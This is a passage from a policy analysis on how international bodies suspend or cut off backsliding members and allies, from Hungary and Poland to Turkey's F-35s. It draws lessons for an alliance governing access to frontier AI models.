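The Commission opened a case against Poland in December 2017, after the governing Law and Justice party passed laws that gave politicians control over the courts. The Parliament opened one against Hungary on 12 September 2018. DEM-DEC's *Article 7 EU* lists the Parliament's concerns, which included the electoral system, judges' independence, corruption and academic freedom. Ministers questioned both governments at hearings for years but never voted on either case.

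The usual explanation is that the two governments protected each other. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, promised to veto any sanctions against Poland, and Poland promised the same for Hungary. After Law and Justice lost power in 2023, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, offered Orbán similar protection.

This explains why the leaders never considered suspending votes, but not why the ministers never issued a warning, since one friendly government can't stop 21 others. Other considerations probably held the ministers back. A warning would have lost Hungary's goodwill without imposing any penalty, and the EU needed Hungary's agreement on sanctions against Russia and other matters that require unanimity. A vote that fell short of 21 would also have seemed to clear Hungary of wrongdoing. And until 2021 Orbán's party belonged to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest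 group in the Parliament, which gave other conservative governments a reason to be lenient with him.

Dimitry Kochenov, a legal scholar, complains that the EU's institutions responded to the crisis with more non-binding rules instead of solving it. The Commission withdrew its case against Poland in May 2024, five months after Donald Tusk's government took office. Tusk's ministers had presented a plan for repairing the courts, but the president, an ally of the previous government, was still blocking the laws needed to carry it out.

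### Withholding money and research grants

In December 2020 the EU adopted a different tool, the budget conditionality regulation, which lets it withhold money from a member whose breaches of the rule of law harm the EU's budget or seriously risk doing so. The regulation does not apply to a government that censors the press but spends its grants honestly.

The voting rule is much easier to meet. The Commission proposes a measure, and the Council can adopt it with 15 of the 27 states if they have 65% of the EU's population. The accused state votes too, but in 2022 Poland and Hungary together had only about a tenth of the population, far too little to block a decision.

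The regulation still took almost two years to have any effect. The other leaders had agreed that the Commission would wait for a court ruling on whether the regulation was lawful, in order to get Poland and Hungary to accept the EU's seven-year budget. The court upheld it in February 2022, and the Commission opened a case against Hungary that April. In December the Council froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funding. The Commission had proposed €7.5 billion, but Hungary used the votes it still had to block an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and an agreement on corporate tax, and the governments reduced the penalty in a deal that settled all of these matters.

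The EU also held back other money under the rules of individual funds, including its pandemic recovery fund. In May 2026 the total was €17.6 billion (Racz, 2026, *€16.4bn of EU funds to Hungary now conditionally unblocked*), roughly 8% of Hungary's annual GDP. Orbán made some concessions. In 2023 Hungary strengthened its judges' self-governing council, and that December the Commission released €10.2 billion (Portfolio, 2023, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*). It did so the day before a summit at which Orbán could have blocked membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release.

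#### The Hungarian universities

The December 2022 decision also contains the closest precedent for cutting a member off from shared research. Orbán's government had handed most of Hungary's state universities to "public interest trusts", foundations whose board members served for life and included government ministers. The Council judged that this created conflicts of interest and barred the Commission from making new funding commitments to the trusts, or to anything they ran, under programmes including Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and Erasmus+, which pays for student exchanges.

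The ban applied to institutions under trusts, not to the whole country, so Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest, which was not under a trust, could still win grants. Projects with signed contracts continued. Scientists at trust universities could join new Horizon projects if somebody else paid for their part, and they kept everything they had already learned.

The ban didn't persuade Orbán to give up the trusts. Several ministers left the boards in early 2023, but the Commission decided that the changes to the rules didn't go far enough. The government set up its own exchange and research schemes to replace some of the lost money. Much of the harm fell on students and researchers, few of whom had any say in who ran their universities.

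An AI alliance could copy this design by, for example, stopping new projects with a security ministry or a laboratory run by the ruling party while letting hospitals and independent universities keep their access. But the Hungarian trusts were easy to identify because the government had created them by law. A government could get around a ban on its interior ministry by having another office submit the requests.

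### After Hungary's 2026 election

In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán, who had governed for 16 years. Magyar had campaigned partly on getting the frozen EU funds released. By the end of May the Commission had a plan to release €16.4 billion in stages, and Hungary had agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget.

The procedure for lifting the budget measures then took only 34 days. Hungary sent the Commission a written notification of its reforms on 9 September, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026). Two weeks later the Commission proposed ending the measures. The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* (2026) lists its reasons, including stricter rules on public contracts and stronger powers for Hungary's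 anti-corruption authority. The Council agreed on 13 October.

Hungary got back only €4.2 billion of the original €6.3 billion because the deadline for spending the rest had passed, so the new government bore part of the penalty for its predecessor's conduct. According to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), the universities are also still waiting for the research and exchange programmes, which could resume in spring 2027 once the two sides conclude the necessary agreements.

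Article 7 has moved more slowly. In June Magyar hoped to end the case by October or November, according to Daily News Hungary. The EPP Group, which Magyar's party has joined, called for its closure in *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary* (2026). But in November the Commission still found some anti-corruption and judicial measures incomplete, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026). On 7 December, Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that Socialist MEPs wanted further reforms and that the case had become caught up in negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle.

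The funding freeze may have helped bring Orbán down. It gave Magyar a concrete promise to make and hurt an economy that was already weak. But Hungary also had high inflation and a run of scandals, so nobody can tell whether Orbán would have lost without the freeze. In both Poland and Hungary, most of the repairs began only after voters had changed the government.

### Coups elsewhere

#### The Council of Europe

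The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 members and runs the European Court of Human Rights. Under its statute, the members' foreign ministers can suspend a state that seriously violates human rights or the rule of law, and then ask it to leave.

Army officers seized power in Greece in April 1967. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against the regime at the Council of Europe, and a commission of independent lawyers found that it practised torture. In December 1969, as the Council's ministers were about to vote on suspension, Greece announced its withdrawal. The dictatorship collapsed in 1974 after backing a disastrous coup in Cyprus, and Greece rejoined the Council within months. NATO had kept Greece as a member throughout, and neither its tolerance nor the Council's pressure seems to have decided when the regime fell.

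Russia kept its membership of the Council of Europe through two decades in which its elections and press became steadily less free. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Council's parliamentary assembly took away the Russian delegates' votes. Russia stopped attending and later stopped paying its dues, and in 2019 the assembly restored the votes. The Council's ministers suspended Russia the day after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and ended its membership three weeks later, in response to the war rather than the loss of democracy.

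#### The Americas

In June 2009 soldiers put Honduras's president, Manuel Zelaya, on a plane to Costa Rica. The Organization of American States (OAS) suspended the country within a week. All 33 other active members voted in favour, though the rules required only two-thirds. Honduras returned in June 2011, after a new government had let Zelaya come home.

Venezuela's democracy eroded over many years. In June 2018, a resolution by critics of President Nicolás Maduro to move the OAS towards suspending Venezuela won 19 votes, but suspension itself would have needed 24. Several Caribbean states that had received cheap Venezuelan oil abstained or voted no.

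Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, is the best example of how these rules can be misused. In June 2012 Paraguay's Senate removed President Fernando Lugo after a trial of about a day, in which the defence had two hours to speak. The constitution allowed the Senate to remove presidents, but the neighbours objected to the haste. A week later Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay suspended Paraguay at a summit that its new government could not attend. They also agreed there to admit Venezuela, which Paraguay's Senate had been blocking for years, so the suspension gave them something they already wanted, whatever they thought of the trial. Paraguay returned after its 2013 election, and in 2017 Mercosur suspended Venezuela for breaking with democracy.

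#### The African Union

The African Union's founding act bars governments that come to power by unconstitutional means from taking part in the Union's activities. The Union has applied the rule to Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon and others, often within days of a coup. It made an exception for Chad in 2021, when the army installed the late president's son.

The African Union's definition of an unconstitutional change of government also includes amending a constitution to prevent a democratic handover of power, but the union has hardly ever enforced this part. In 2020, Guinea's President Alpha Condé changed the constitution and won a third term, and neither the African Union nor the West African bloc ECOWAS suspended the country. Both suspended it after soldiers overthrew Condé in September 2021.

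| Body | What triggers suspension | Votes needed | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 7 | Serious and persistent breach of EU values | All other leaders, then a qualified majority of ministers | Poland and Hungary: no vote |
| EU budget regulation (withholds money, not votes) | Rule-of-law breaches that endanger EU money | 15 of 27 states with 65% of the population | Hungary, 2022 |
| Council of Europe | Serious violation of human rights or the rule of law | Two-thirds | Greece left before the vote, 1969; Russia, 2022 |
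| OAS | Overthrow or unconstitutional interruption of democracy | Two-thirds | Honduras, 2009 |
| African Union | Unconstitutional change of government | Consensus or two-thirds of a 15-member council | Coups in Mali, Guinea, Niger and others |
| Mercosur | Breakdown of the democratic order | All other members | Paraguay, 2012; Venezuela, 2017 |

### What the larger studies found

The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas have collected the most complete record of states leaving international organisations. It covers 534 organisations and 198 countries, and they describe it in Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*. They count 387 withdrawals and 101 suspensions between 1914 and 2022, with the first suspension in 1939. Almost 70% of the suspensions followed coups, serious election irregularities or large losses of democracy and human rights. Suspensions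 became more common from the late 1990s until 2013 and then declined.

Their record is consistent with organisations punishing coups and overlooking erosion, but it doesn't prove this, because that 70% includes both. The totals suggest that most erosion goes unpunished. Organisations made about 70 suspensions for loss of democracy in 83 years, less than one a year, while Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries in decline in 2025 alone. The comparison is rough because many declining countries belong to no organisation with a democracy clause.

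Organisations may punish coups more than slow democratic erosion partly because of where coups happen. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that a country is less likely to be suspended if it is rich, has oil or is allied to a regional power. Recent coups have mostly happened in poor states, while slow erosion has also affected richer, better-connected ones. But wealth and connections can't explain the different responses to Guinea in 2020 and 2021, when it was the same country with the same neighbours. The African Union also suspended Egypt two days after its 2013 coup, despite the country's size. A coup has a date and obvious culprits, and most democracy clauses describe one fairly exactly, whereas an elected government that packs its courts can point to its election victory.

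*The Reputational Consequences of IO Membership Suspension for Democratic Backsliding*, a draft paper by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), found that suspension had no effect on a country's level of democracy or on how soon it held an election. But suspended countries got worse political-risk ratings, lost investor confidence and were more likely to face sanctions from other organisations. The damage was larger for economically weak states and when the organisation consisted mostly of democracies. Because suspension usually follows a crisis that would itself frighten investors, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas modelled the causes of suspension separately from its effects and controlled for the loss of democracy.

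That result covers ordinary suspensions, which usually take away a state's votes and its seat at meetings but don't affect its trade. Losing access to frontier AI would probably hurt more, as losing EU money did. But harsher penalties can still fail. The same paper cites research that found economic sanctions effective in only about 25% of cases.

### Exclude a member or keep it in?

Supporters of exclusion expect the threat of it to change how governments behave. This benefit is hard to measure because deterred coups leave no record, but one case in Paraguay comes close to showing it. In April 1996 the army chief, Lino Oviedo, defied the president's order to step down and threatened a coup. Brazil and Argentina warned that Paraguay could lose its place in Mercosur, the United States and the OAS added their own pressure, and the coup attempt failed. Mercosur wrote its democracy clause afterwards.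 The warning worked on a general who needed support within days, whereas Orbán had years to find other funding and allies.

Another reason to exclude a member is that it can do harm from inside. In early 2026 Hungary held up a €90 billion EU loan to Ukraine for two months, and the EU approved it only when Orbán's government lifted its veto after losing the election (Liboreiro 2026). Hungary's veto had also stalled Ukraine's membership talks, which resumed under Magyar. A member of an AI alliance could do similar damage by blocking security rules. It could also use shared models to spy on journalists, which would make its partners complicit in a way that sharing a customs union wouldn't.

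One argument for keeping a member in is that its partners would otherwise lose influence over it. When Russia left the Council of Europe, it also left the European Court of Human Rights, so Russians can no longer bring cases there over anything their government has done since September 2022. More than 17,000 Russian cases were pending when it left. Russia had ignored many of the court's judgments, but it had paid compensation in many cases, and a judgment was at least an official finding in the victim's favour. Hungary's students and scientists were also harmed by decisions they hadn't made.

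An excluded state may move closer to rivals. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule and suspended by ECOWAS, left the bloc in January 2025 and formed their own alliance, with Russia as a security partner. ECOWAS had closed borders with Niger and threatened an invasion, which gave the officers a popular grievance. But the punishment seems to have sped up a shift that had already begun, since Mali had hired Russian mercenaries in 2021, before ECOWAS imposed its heaviest sanctions, and all three governments had quarrelled with France.

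Keeping a backsliding state in an alliance doesn't prevent it from drifting toward autocracies. Meyerrose and Nooruddin (2022), in *The Authoritarian Trojan Horse Threatening Liberal International Organizations*, describe backsliding states joining established autocracies in new organisations meant to offset the power of Western ones. Hungary kept buying Russian gas and trying to attract Chinese factories while a full member of the EU and NATO.

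A study of 532 organisations (corresponding author von Borzyskowski) found that they generally survive when a member withdraws, though they can end sooner if a founding member leaves. An AI alliance with a handful of founders, one of which owned most of the computing power, would be more vulnerable to a departure than most organisations.

Neither side has strong evidence that its approach restores democracy. The better argument for exclusion is therefore that it limits what a member whose democracy is declining can do with shared technology, even if its government doesn't change. An alliance can also suspend a government's access without ending its membership. A member that still attends meetings has something to lose and can hear what it must do to regain access.

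### Who judges, and how members return

Under Article 7, the accused state can't vote, but its allies can. Excluding only the accused isn't enough if another member expects to be accused next. This could become a bigger problem. *The Third Wave of Autocratization and International Organization Membership*, which tracked 73 organisations up to 2020, found that some organisations once made up entirely of democracies no longer were, because members in Europe and Latin America had become less democratic.

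An AI alliance could bar members under formal investigation from voting on each other's cases. Such a rule would have stopped Poland and Hungary from protecting each other. But a majority could misuse it by opening weak cases to take away members' votes. An independent body should therefore decide whether an investigation is justified, much as lawyers established the facts about Greece before ministers considered the penalty. Paraguay's case also suggests that if a suspended state has been blocking new members, the alliance should wait to admit them until that state returns or a fixed period ends.

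The accused member also needs a fair and timely hearing. EU ministers held hearings on Poland and Hungary for years without reaching a decision, while Paraguay's new government couldn't attend the summit that suspended it. An alliance could freeze new shipments of chips or model weights at once and hold the hearing within, say, 30 days. The freeze would end automatically if the members hadn't confirmed it by a set date.

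Almost 80% of suspended countries eventually return, according to Good Authority. They don't always return as democracies. The African Union readmitted Egypt in 2014 and Gabon in 2025 after their coup leaders won presidential elections, although its charter bars people who take power unconstitutionally from standing in the elections meant to restore democracy. If readmission requires only an election, a coup leader can regain membership for the country by organising and winning one.

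Demanding complete reform first has the opposite fault, because it punishes a new government for damage it is trying to repair. Poland's president could block Tusk's court reforms, and Magyar inherited judges and officials whom Orbán's party had chosen. An AI alliance could restore access in stages, starting with the access that is easiest to revoke. A returning member would regain access to hosted models soon after a fair election. It would get model weights only after an outside panel confirmed that its courts and press were free again, and perhaps only after a second election.

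## What happened when allies were cut off from intelligence or technology they had shared?

Governments have cut allies off from secrets or weapons over leaks, disputes about warship visits, the purchase of a Russian missile system and a nuclear test, but hardly ever over a loss of democracy. These cases are still the best evidence about revocation, because what allies lost ranged from intelligence reports to uranium, and some lost far more than others.

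### Information and originator control

Five Eyes partners share intelligence under originator control, so a recipient needs the supplier's consent before passing it on. If British analysts tell American officials about an arms shipment and the Americans want to warn Germany, Britain can agree, refuse, or supply a version that hides how it got the information.

The agreements behind this practice are usually secret, but Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes the terms that Britain and the United States adopted in 1961. Each side promised not to release the other's information to a third government without approval, to protect it about as well as the supplier did, and to use it only "for the purpose given".

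Originator control doesn't let a supplier delete a report from a recipient's files. Recipients mostly obey the supplier's conditions because they want to keep receiving reports, and the supplier has to attach those conditions before it shares. In 2002 American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, after receiving inaccurate Canadian intelligence about him, and sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry later found that Canadian police had handed over their files without the usual restrictions on use.

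The rule can also weaken democratic oversight. Some governments treat their own oversight bodies as third parties, so a parliamentary committee may need a foreign agency's consent to see what its own country's intelligence agencies received. Privacy International suggests an explicit exception for oversight bodies. An AI alliance would need the same exception, or a member could cite its allies' secrecy rules to keep its own parliament from learning how it used a shared model.

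#### Australia, 1948

In the 1940s American and British codebreakers read some of the telegrams between Moscow and the Soviet embassy in Canberra, in an operation later known as Venona. The telegrams showed that about a dozen Australians had given the embassy information, as Horner recounts in *The ‘fourth arm’ of Australia’s defence*. Percy Sillitoe, the head of Britain's MI5, flew to Canberra in February 1948 to warn the prime minister, Ben Chifley. Sillitoe couldn't reveal the source, and Chifley saw no need for a new security service. On 20 May the US Defense Department banned the transfer of classified information to Australia, according to Cain's *Venona and the banning of the Communist Party of Australia* (2010).

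The Americans were worried about Chifley's Labor government as well as spies. The US Navy, which had objected to giving Australia missile data, described the government as leftist and politically immature. Cain quotes Sillitoe as saying that some of the American officials involved thought no settlement was possible while Labor was in power.

The ban also put Britain in an awkward position. Britain and Australia were building a rocket range at Woomera, in the South Australian desert, and the United States didn't want its secrets to reach Australia through British scientists. History Commons describes a British government file containing letters about American threats to stop sharing information with Britain as well. In February 1949 Australia's ambassador told Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, that he understood some missile information was still getting through by way of a third country,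 presumably Britain, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949).

Australia eventually reformed. In July 1948 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, told Chifley about the intercepted telegrams, and in September Chifley agreed to set up a service modelled on MI5. He delayed while he appealed once more to Washington, which refused. In March 1949 he announced what became the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO). The next month his top defence official, Frederick Shedden, assured Acheson that MI5 expected Australian safeguards to equal Britain's once ASIO was running, according to another State Department memorandum, but the ban stayed in place.

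Washington relaxed the embargo on 14 March 1950, after almost 22 months, and only to let Britain pass limited technical information to Australia. Robert Menzies's conservative coalition had defeated Labor three months earlier. The timing fits Sillitoe's account that the Americans were waiting for a different government, although ASIO had also had a year to establish itself by then.

ASIO's later work is a warning for an alliance concerned with democracy, because allies that insist on tighter security may strengthen agencies that an elected leader could later turn on opponents. In 1951, after the courts had struck down a law banning the Communist Party, Menzies held a referendum on giving the government power to deal with communists. ASIO's head gave him surveillance material on the party and suggested that he use some of it in speeches. Horner writes that ASIO's charter did not authorise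 help with a purely political campaign. The referendum narrowly failed.

#### New Zealand, 1985

In 1984 New Zealand elected a Labour government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of the country. On 4 February 1985 the government refused a visit by the American destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the United States would not confirm or deny that the ship carried nuclear weapons. President Reagan then cut back military and related ties. Under the White House's *United States Policy Toward the New Zealand Government* (1985), the cuts were to last until New Zealand changed its policy, but there would be no economic sanctions.

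In a memo in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *ANZUS* folder, the US secretary of state, George Shultz, told Reagan that the cuts were "unlikely in and of themselves" to change New Zealand's policy. The folder is named after the defence treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Shultz mainly wanted to show other allies, especially Australia, that refusing American ships had consequences. The Pentagon cancelled joint exercises and official visits. It let New Zealanders finish training courses they had begun, and left exchange posts empty as each officer's tour ended. In October Reagan kept the cuts and ended New Zealand's favoured status as an arms buyer, under the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985).

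The same directive lists intelligence among the cuts, but New Zealand accounts suggest that some sharing continued. NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to NZ* refers to the loss of "visible" intelligence ties. Gerald Hensley, who chaired the New Zealand Intelligence Council at the time, recalled in the NZ Herald a 1985 agreement that signals intelligence sharing would not change. *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, in the official encyclopedia Te Ara, likewise describes the country's signals agency as working within Five Eyes throughout and opening a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989.

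Both accounts could be true if Washington stopped the reports and briefings it gave New Zealand directly but kept it in the signals network. Removing New Zealand from that network would have hurt it. According to a secret report from the mid-1980s, which Schneier quotes in *New Zealand Espionage History*, most of the raw material its signals agency used came from British and American sources. But the other four partners would have lost New Zealand's stations, which listened to communications across the South Pacific.

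New Zealand wrote its ban into law in 1987 and has kept it. The United States gave way after more than 25 years. The two governments settled their dispute with the Wellington Declaration in 2010, and in 2012 the United States let New Zealand's warships back into American bases, according to ADST, an association that collects American diplomats' recollections.

#### Portugal, 1974–75

While Portugal was still a dictatorship, it took part in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers discussed how the alliance might use nuclear weapons. A British minister confirmed its membership to the House of Lords in February 1974 (Hansard, 1974). Army officers overthrew the regime in April, and the Communist Party joined a provisional government in May. The allies then stopped sharing nuclear secrets with Portugal, and Portugal stayed away from the group.

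Portugal's exclusion seems to have been informal. The group's smaller members rotated through its seats, which may have made an absence easier to explain. American leaders were considering a much harsher response. In March 1975 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told President Ford that the United States would probably have to "drive them from NATO", according to the State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976*. Kissinger feared that communists would rule through the army even if they lost the elections.

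In Portugal, moderate parties won most of the votes in April 1975, moderate officers put down a far-left revolt that November, and the country adopted a democratic constitution in 1976. There is no good evidence that losing access to nuclear secrets affected any of this. The allies had trusted a dictatorship with their nuclear plans for years, then stopped during the 19 months in which the country was becoming a democracy. Their worry about leaks to Moscow was reasonable, but judging Portugal by that risk favored the dictatorship over the emerging democracy.

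### Know-how: Britain after 1946

In 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb, and about two dozen scientists from the British side moved to Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed it. A year later the two leaders privately agreed to continue collaborating after the war. Roosevelt died in 1945, and the American copy of the second agreement went missing. The British sent Washington a photocopy, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, doubted it was genuine, according to the UK Defence Journal.

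Few members of Congress knew about either agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. News that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, had given atomic secrets to the Soviet Union had strengthened the case for secrecy. The act took effect on 1 January 1947 and ended nuclear cooperation with Britain and Canada. A week later a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb.

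Britain still had what its scientists remembered. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the British project, and in October 1952 his team exploded a plutonium bomb off Western Australia that closely resembled the one dropped on Nagasaki. Producing plutonium was harder because the Americans had never let British scientists into their plutonium factories, and Britain had to develop its own methods. The main American reactors were cooled by water, but Britain built two air-cooled ones at Windscale in northern England, and one of these caught fire in 1957.

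The law didn't end all contact. In January 1948 the two governments agreed to exchange information in nine limited areas, while the United States got a larger share of the available uranium. Talks about fuller sharing broke down in early 1950 when Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists it had sent to Los Alamos, for passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Automatic Ballpoint's *Underground Testing* (2010), an essay on a personal blog, argues that cooperation merely went "underground" for twelve years, but that is probably too strong.

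By 1957 Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, so it had something to trade. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, that October also made Americans more eager to pool science with their allies. Congress changed the law, and the two countries signed the Mutual Defense Agreement on 3 July 1958, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement*. In 2024 they were amending it to last indefinitely, although *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) finds that cooperation under it has fluctuated.

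The cut-off lasted eleven and a half years. It cost Britain money and delayed its atomic work by several years, but it also gave British ministers a reason to want an independent weapon. If American policy was meant to limit the number of countries with atomic bombs, it failed to stop Britain, the country best placed to make one.

### Equipment and support: Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the programme to develop the F-35 fighter in 2002 and planned to buy 100 aircraft. In 2017 it agreed to buy the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. The United States feared that the S-400's radar would collect data on how to detect the F-35, and that Russian technicians would see that data. Deliveries began on 12 July 2019, and the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme five days later.

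Turkey formally received its first F-35 at a ceremony in Texas in June 2018, but its aircraft stayed in the United States while its pilots trained, so Washington could keep the jets simply by refusing to let them leave. Six were still in storage there this July, according to *Turkey set to reclaim first six F-35 fighters in 2026* (2026), from the Greek site Bankingnews.

Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme was expensive for both sides. *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Turkish firms made more than 900 components and did six or seven percent of the programme's industrial work. In 2019 the Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on finding other suppliers, and expected Turkey to lose about $9 billion in future orders. Turkey had also paid well over $1 billion into the programme. American officials couldn't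 replace the Turkish factories at once, so they kept buying Turkish parts, and the contracts were not largely phased out until 2022.

Turkey's engineers kept their skills, and the country is developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan. Newdick reports that it faces serious development and engine-supply problems. Turkey has also signed an agreement for 20 Eurofighter Typhoons and won American approval to buy 40 new F-16s, but neither is a stealth aircraft.

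In December 2019 Congress wrote the exclusion into law, barring the United States from transferring F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400 and requiring officials to certify to Congress first that Turkey meets the conditions. On 1 December 2026 President Trump announced that Turkey had agreed to give up the system and would get the aircraft. The State Department told Newdick that the department's position had not changed, and US defence secretary Pete Hegseth wants proof that the missiles have gone. *Turkey Could Rejoin F-35 Program After Agreeing to Give Up S-400s* (Satam, 2026) says nobody has officially named a country to take them, though some reports suggest the United Arab Emirates. *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Turkey still wants all 100 aircraft on the original terms.

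Iran is a better guide than Turkey to what happens with aircraft already delivered, because no F-35 ever reached Turkey. Under the Shah, an American ally, Iran received 79 F-14 fighters. After the 1979 revolution, the United States stopped supplying parts. Iran kept a shrinking number of F-14s in service for more than four decades by stripping some aircraft to repair others, making what parts it could and buying more through smugglers. In 2007, the Pentagon shredded its own retired F-14s to keep their parts from reaching Iran.

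### Material: the Tarapur reactors

A supplier can ask for uranium back, unlike know-how, because inspectors can weigh uranium and it can only be in one place. Since 1978 American law has required most new nuclear cooperation agreements to give the United States the right to reclaim nuclear material and equipment if the partner explodes a nuclear device or abandons international inspections. The agreement with India that took effect in 2008 includes this right, but the United States would have to pay fair market value for whatever it took back.

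The United States doesn't seem ever to have used its right to recover nuclear material against an unwilling partner. Spent reactor fuel is dangerously radioactive, so removing it takes heavily shielded containers, a port and the host's cooperation. Recovery has worked when refusing would have been too risky for the host. In 1988 American officials confronted Taiwan with evidence of secret nuclear weapons work. Taiwan, which relied on the United States for its defence, shut down a research reactor and gave up the heavy water it needed to run.

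India was in a stronger position because the United States had agreed in 1963 to supply enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, for 30 years. The material for India's 1974 bomb came from a different reactor, which Canada had supplied and which used American heavy water. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India. The United States kept sending fuel to Tarapur, with delays, until the 1978 law barred exports to countries that, like India, kept some nuclear facilities closed to inspectors.

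In 1980 President Carter overruled American regulators to allow one more shipment of nuclear fuel to India. The House of Representatives voted to stop it, but the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46. Carter's reason was that if the United States stopped supplying fuel, India would consider itself free of its promises under the 1963 agreement, including those to keep Tarapur under inspection and not to extract plutonium from the spent fuel without American consent.

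President Reagan and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi resolved the dispute in 1982 by agreeing that France would supply the fuel and the inspections would continue. China and Russia later took over from France, and both reactors ran until 2020, when India closed them for refurbishment. An American law stopped the American fuel, but India didn't give up its weapons programme or open its other facilities. A supplier that stops deliveries may also lose the promises it obtained in exchange, and at Tarapur those promises mattered more to Washington than the fuel did.

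### Keys and custody

The United States has based nuclear bombs in Europe since the 1950s while keeping custody of them. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey still host some, and most of those countries train pilots to drop them in a war. American troops guard the bombs, and since the 1960s coded locks called permissive action links have prevented anyone without the code from arming them.

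The United States can quickly revoke access to the nuclear weapons it shares with allies because American forces keep custody of them. When Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus in 1974, they removed the weapons from allied aircraft on alert and put them in storage. Neither country could object effectively, and neither left NATO's nuclear arrangements as a result.

Custody is weaker when the weapons are on the ally's soil. When a coup failed in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut the Incirlik air base off from the power grid for about a week and arrested its Turkish commander. Analysts believed that about 50 American nuclear bombs were stored there. The locks would probably have stopped anyone from setting one off, but they couldn't have stopped a large force from seizing the bombs and the nuclear material inside them.

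The European Union had tighter control over Galileo, its satellite navigation system. Anyone can use the open signal, but the encrypted service for governments requires special receivers and regularly updated keys. That service is designed to keep working when an enemy jams other signals. Britain had paid about £1.2 billion towards the system, and a company in Guildford had built the navigation equipment for most of the satellites.

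The EU's 2011 rules, adopted when Britain was a member, let a country outside the Union use the encrypted service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, only if it has signed agreements with the EU. After Britain voted to leave, the European Commission applied the rules strictly. In 2018 it decided to move a backup monitoring centre from England to Spain and began shutting British firms out of sensitive contracts. Britain set aside £92 million to plan its own system, found that one would cost billions, and dropped the idea in 2020. Its armed forces rely on the encrypted signal of GPS, the American equivalent.

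Nobody had to vote to remove Britain from the encrypted service, because the rule covered every non-member. British ministers complained that the EU was treating a close military ally unreasonably, and they had a point about the cost to both sides. But they could hardly call the rule discriminatory, since Britain had helped to write it.

### Stopping a flow and recalling knowledge

| Case | What stopped | How long | What the country kept | How it ended |
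|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | American classified information | 1948–50, then partly eased | British ties, some information through Britain | New security service, then new government |
| New Zealand | Exercises, visits, some intelligence | 1985 to about 2010–12 | Its place in the signals network | The United States accepted the ban |
| Portugal | NATO nuclear secrets | From 1974, during the transition | NATO membership | Moderates prevailed |
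| Britain | Nuclear know-how | 1947–58 | What its scientists had learned | Cooperation resumed after British tests |
| Turkey | F-35s and factory contracts | Since 2019 | Industrial skills | Deal announced, not completed |
| India | American reactor fuel | After 1980 | Reactors and spent fuel | Other countries supplied fuel |
| Britain | Galileo's encrypted service | After Brexit | Open signal, engineering skills | Fell back on GPS |

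A supplier can stop anything it has to keep providing, such as reports, fuel, spare parts and codes, but it can't take back what a country has already learned. How soon the country is affected depends on how much it has in stock. Turkey had no F-35s at home and lost its planned fleet in a day, while Iran's F-14s wore out over decades.

Cutting off supply also works only if nobody else will provide the same thing. France had reactor fuel to sell, but only the American programme could have offered Turkey an F-35. In an alliance, the other members must therefore cut off supply too. The United States could threaten Britain over Australia because Britain needed American secrets more than it needed the rocket range.

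New Zealand fits the rule badly. The United States could have stopped sharing signals intelligence with it but apparently chose not to, since the arrangement was also useful to the other partners. Galileo fits badly too, because retained knowledge is most valuable to a country that can afford the equipment to use it. British engineers kept their knowledge of a system they had helped to build, but it was worth little to British forces without satellites and keys. Penney's memories of Los Alamos were worth a great deal because Britain could obtain plutonium and build the rest itself.

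A supplier can in principle recall nuclear material. Taiwan surrendered some, but the spent fuel at Tarapur stayed in India. The outcome in each case depended on how much the country relied on the United States, which no treaty clause could change.

Cutting off a country is much less reliable as a way to change its policy. New Zealand kept its ban, India kept its weapons programme, and Britain built the bomb. Australia and Turkey did make concessions, though Turkey took seven years to make even a promise, and Australia had MI5's evidence to consider as well as the embargo. Their leaders could also do what was asked without losing office. Chifley could set up a security service, and Turkey's president can sell some missiles. A leader who has packed the courts to stay in power would risk losing power by unpacking them, so a cut-off is unlikely to restore the courts' independence.

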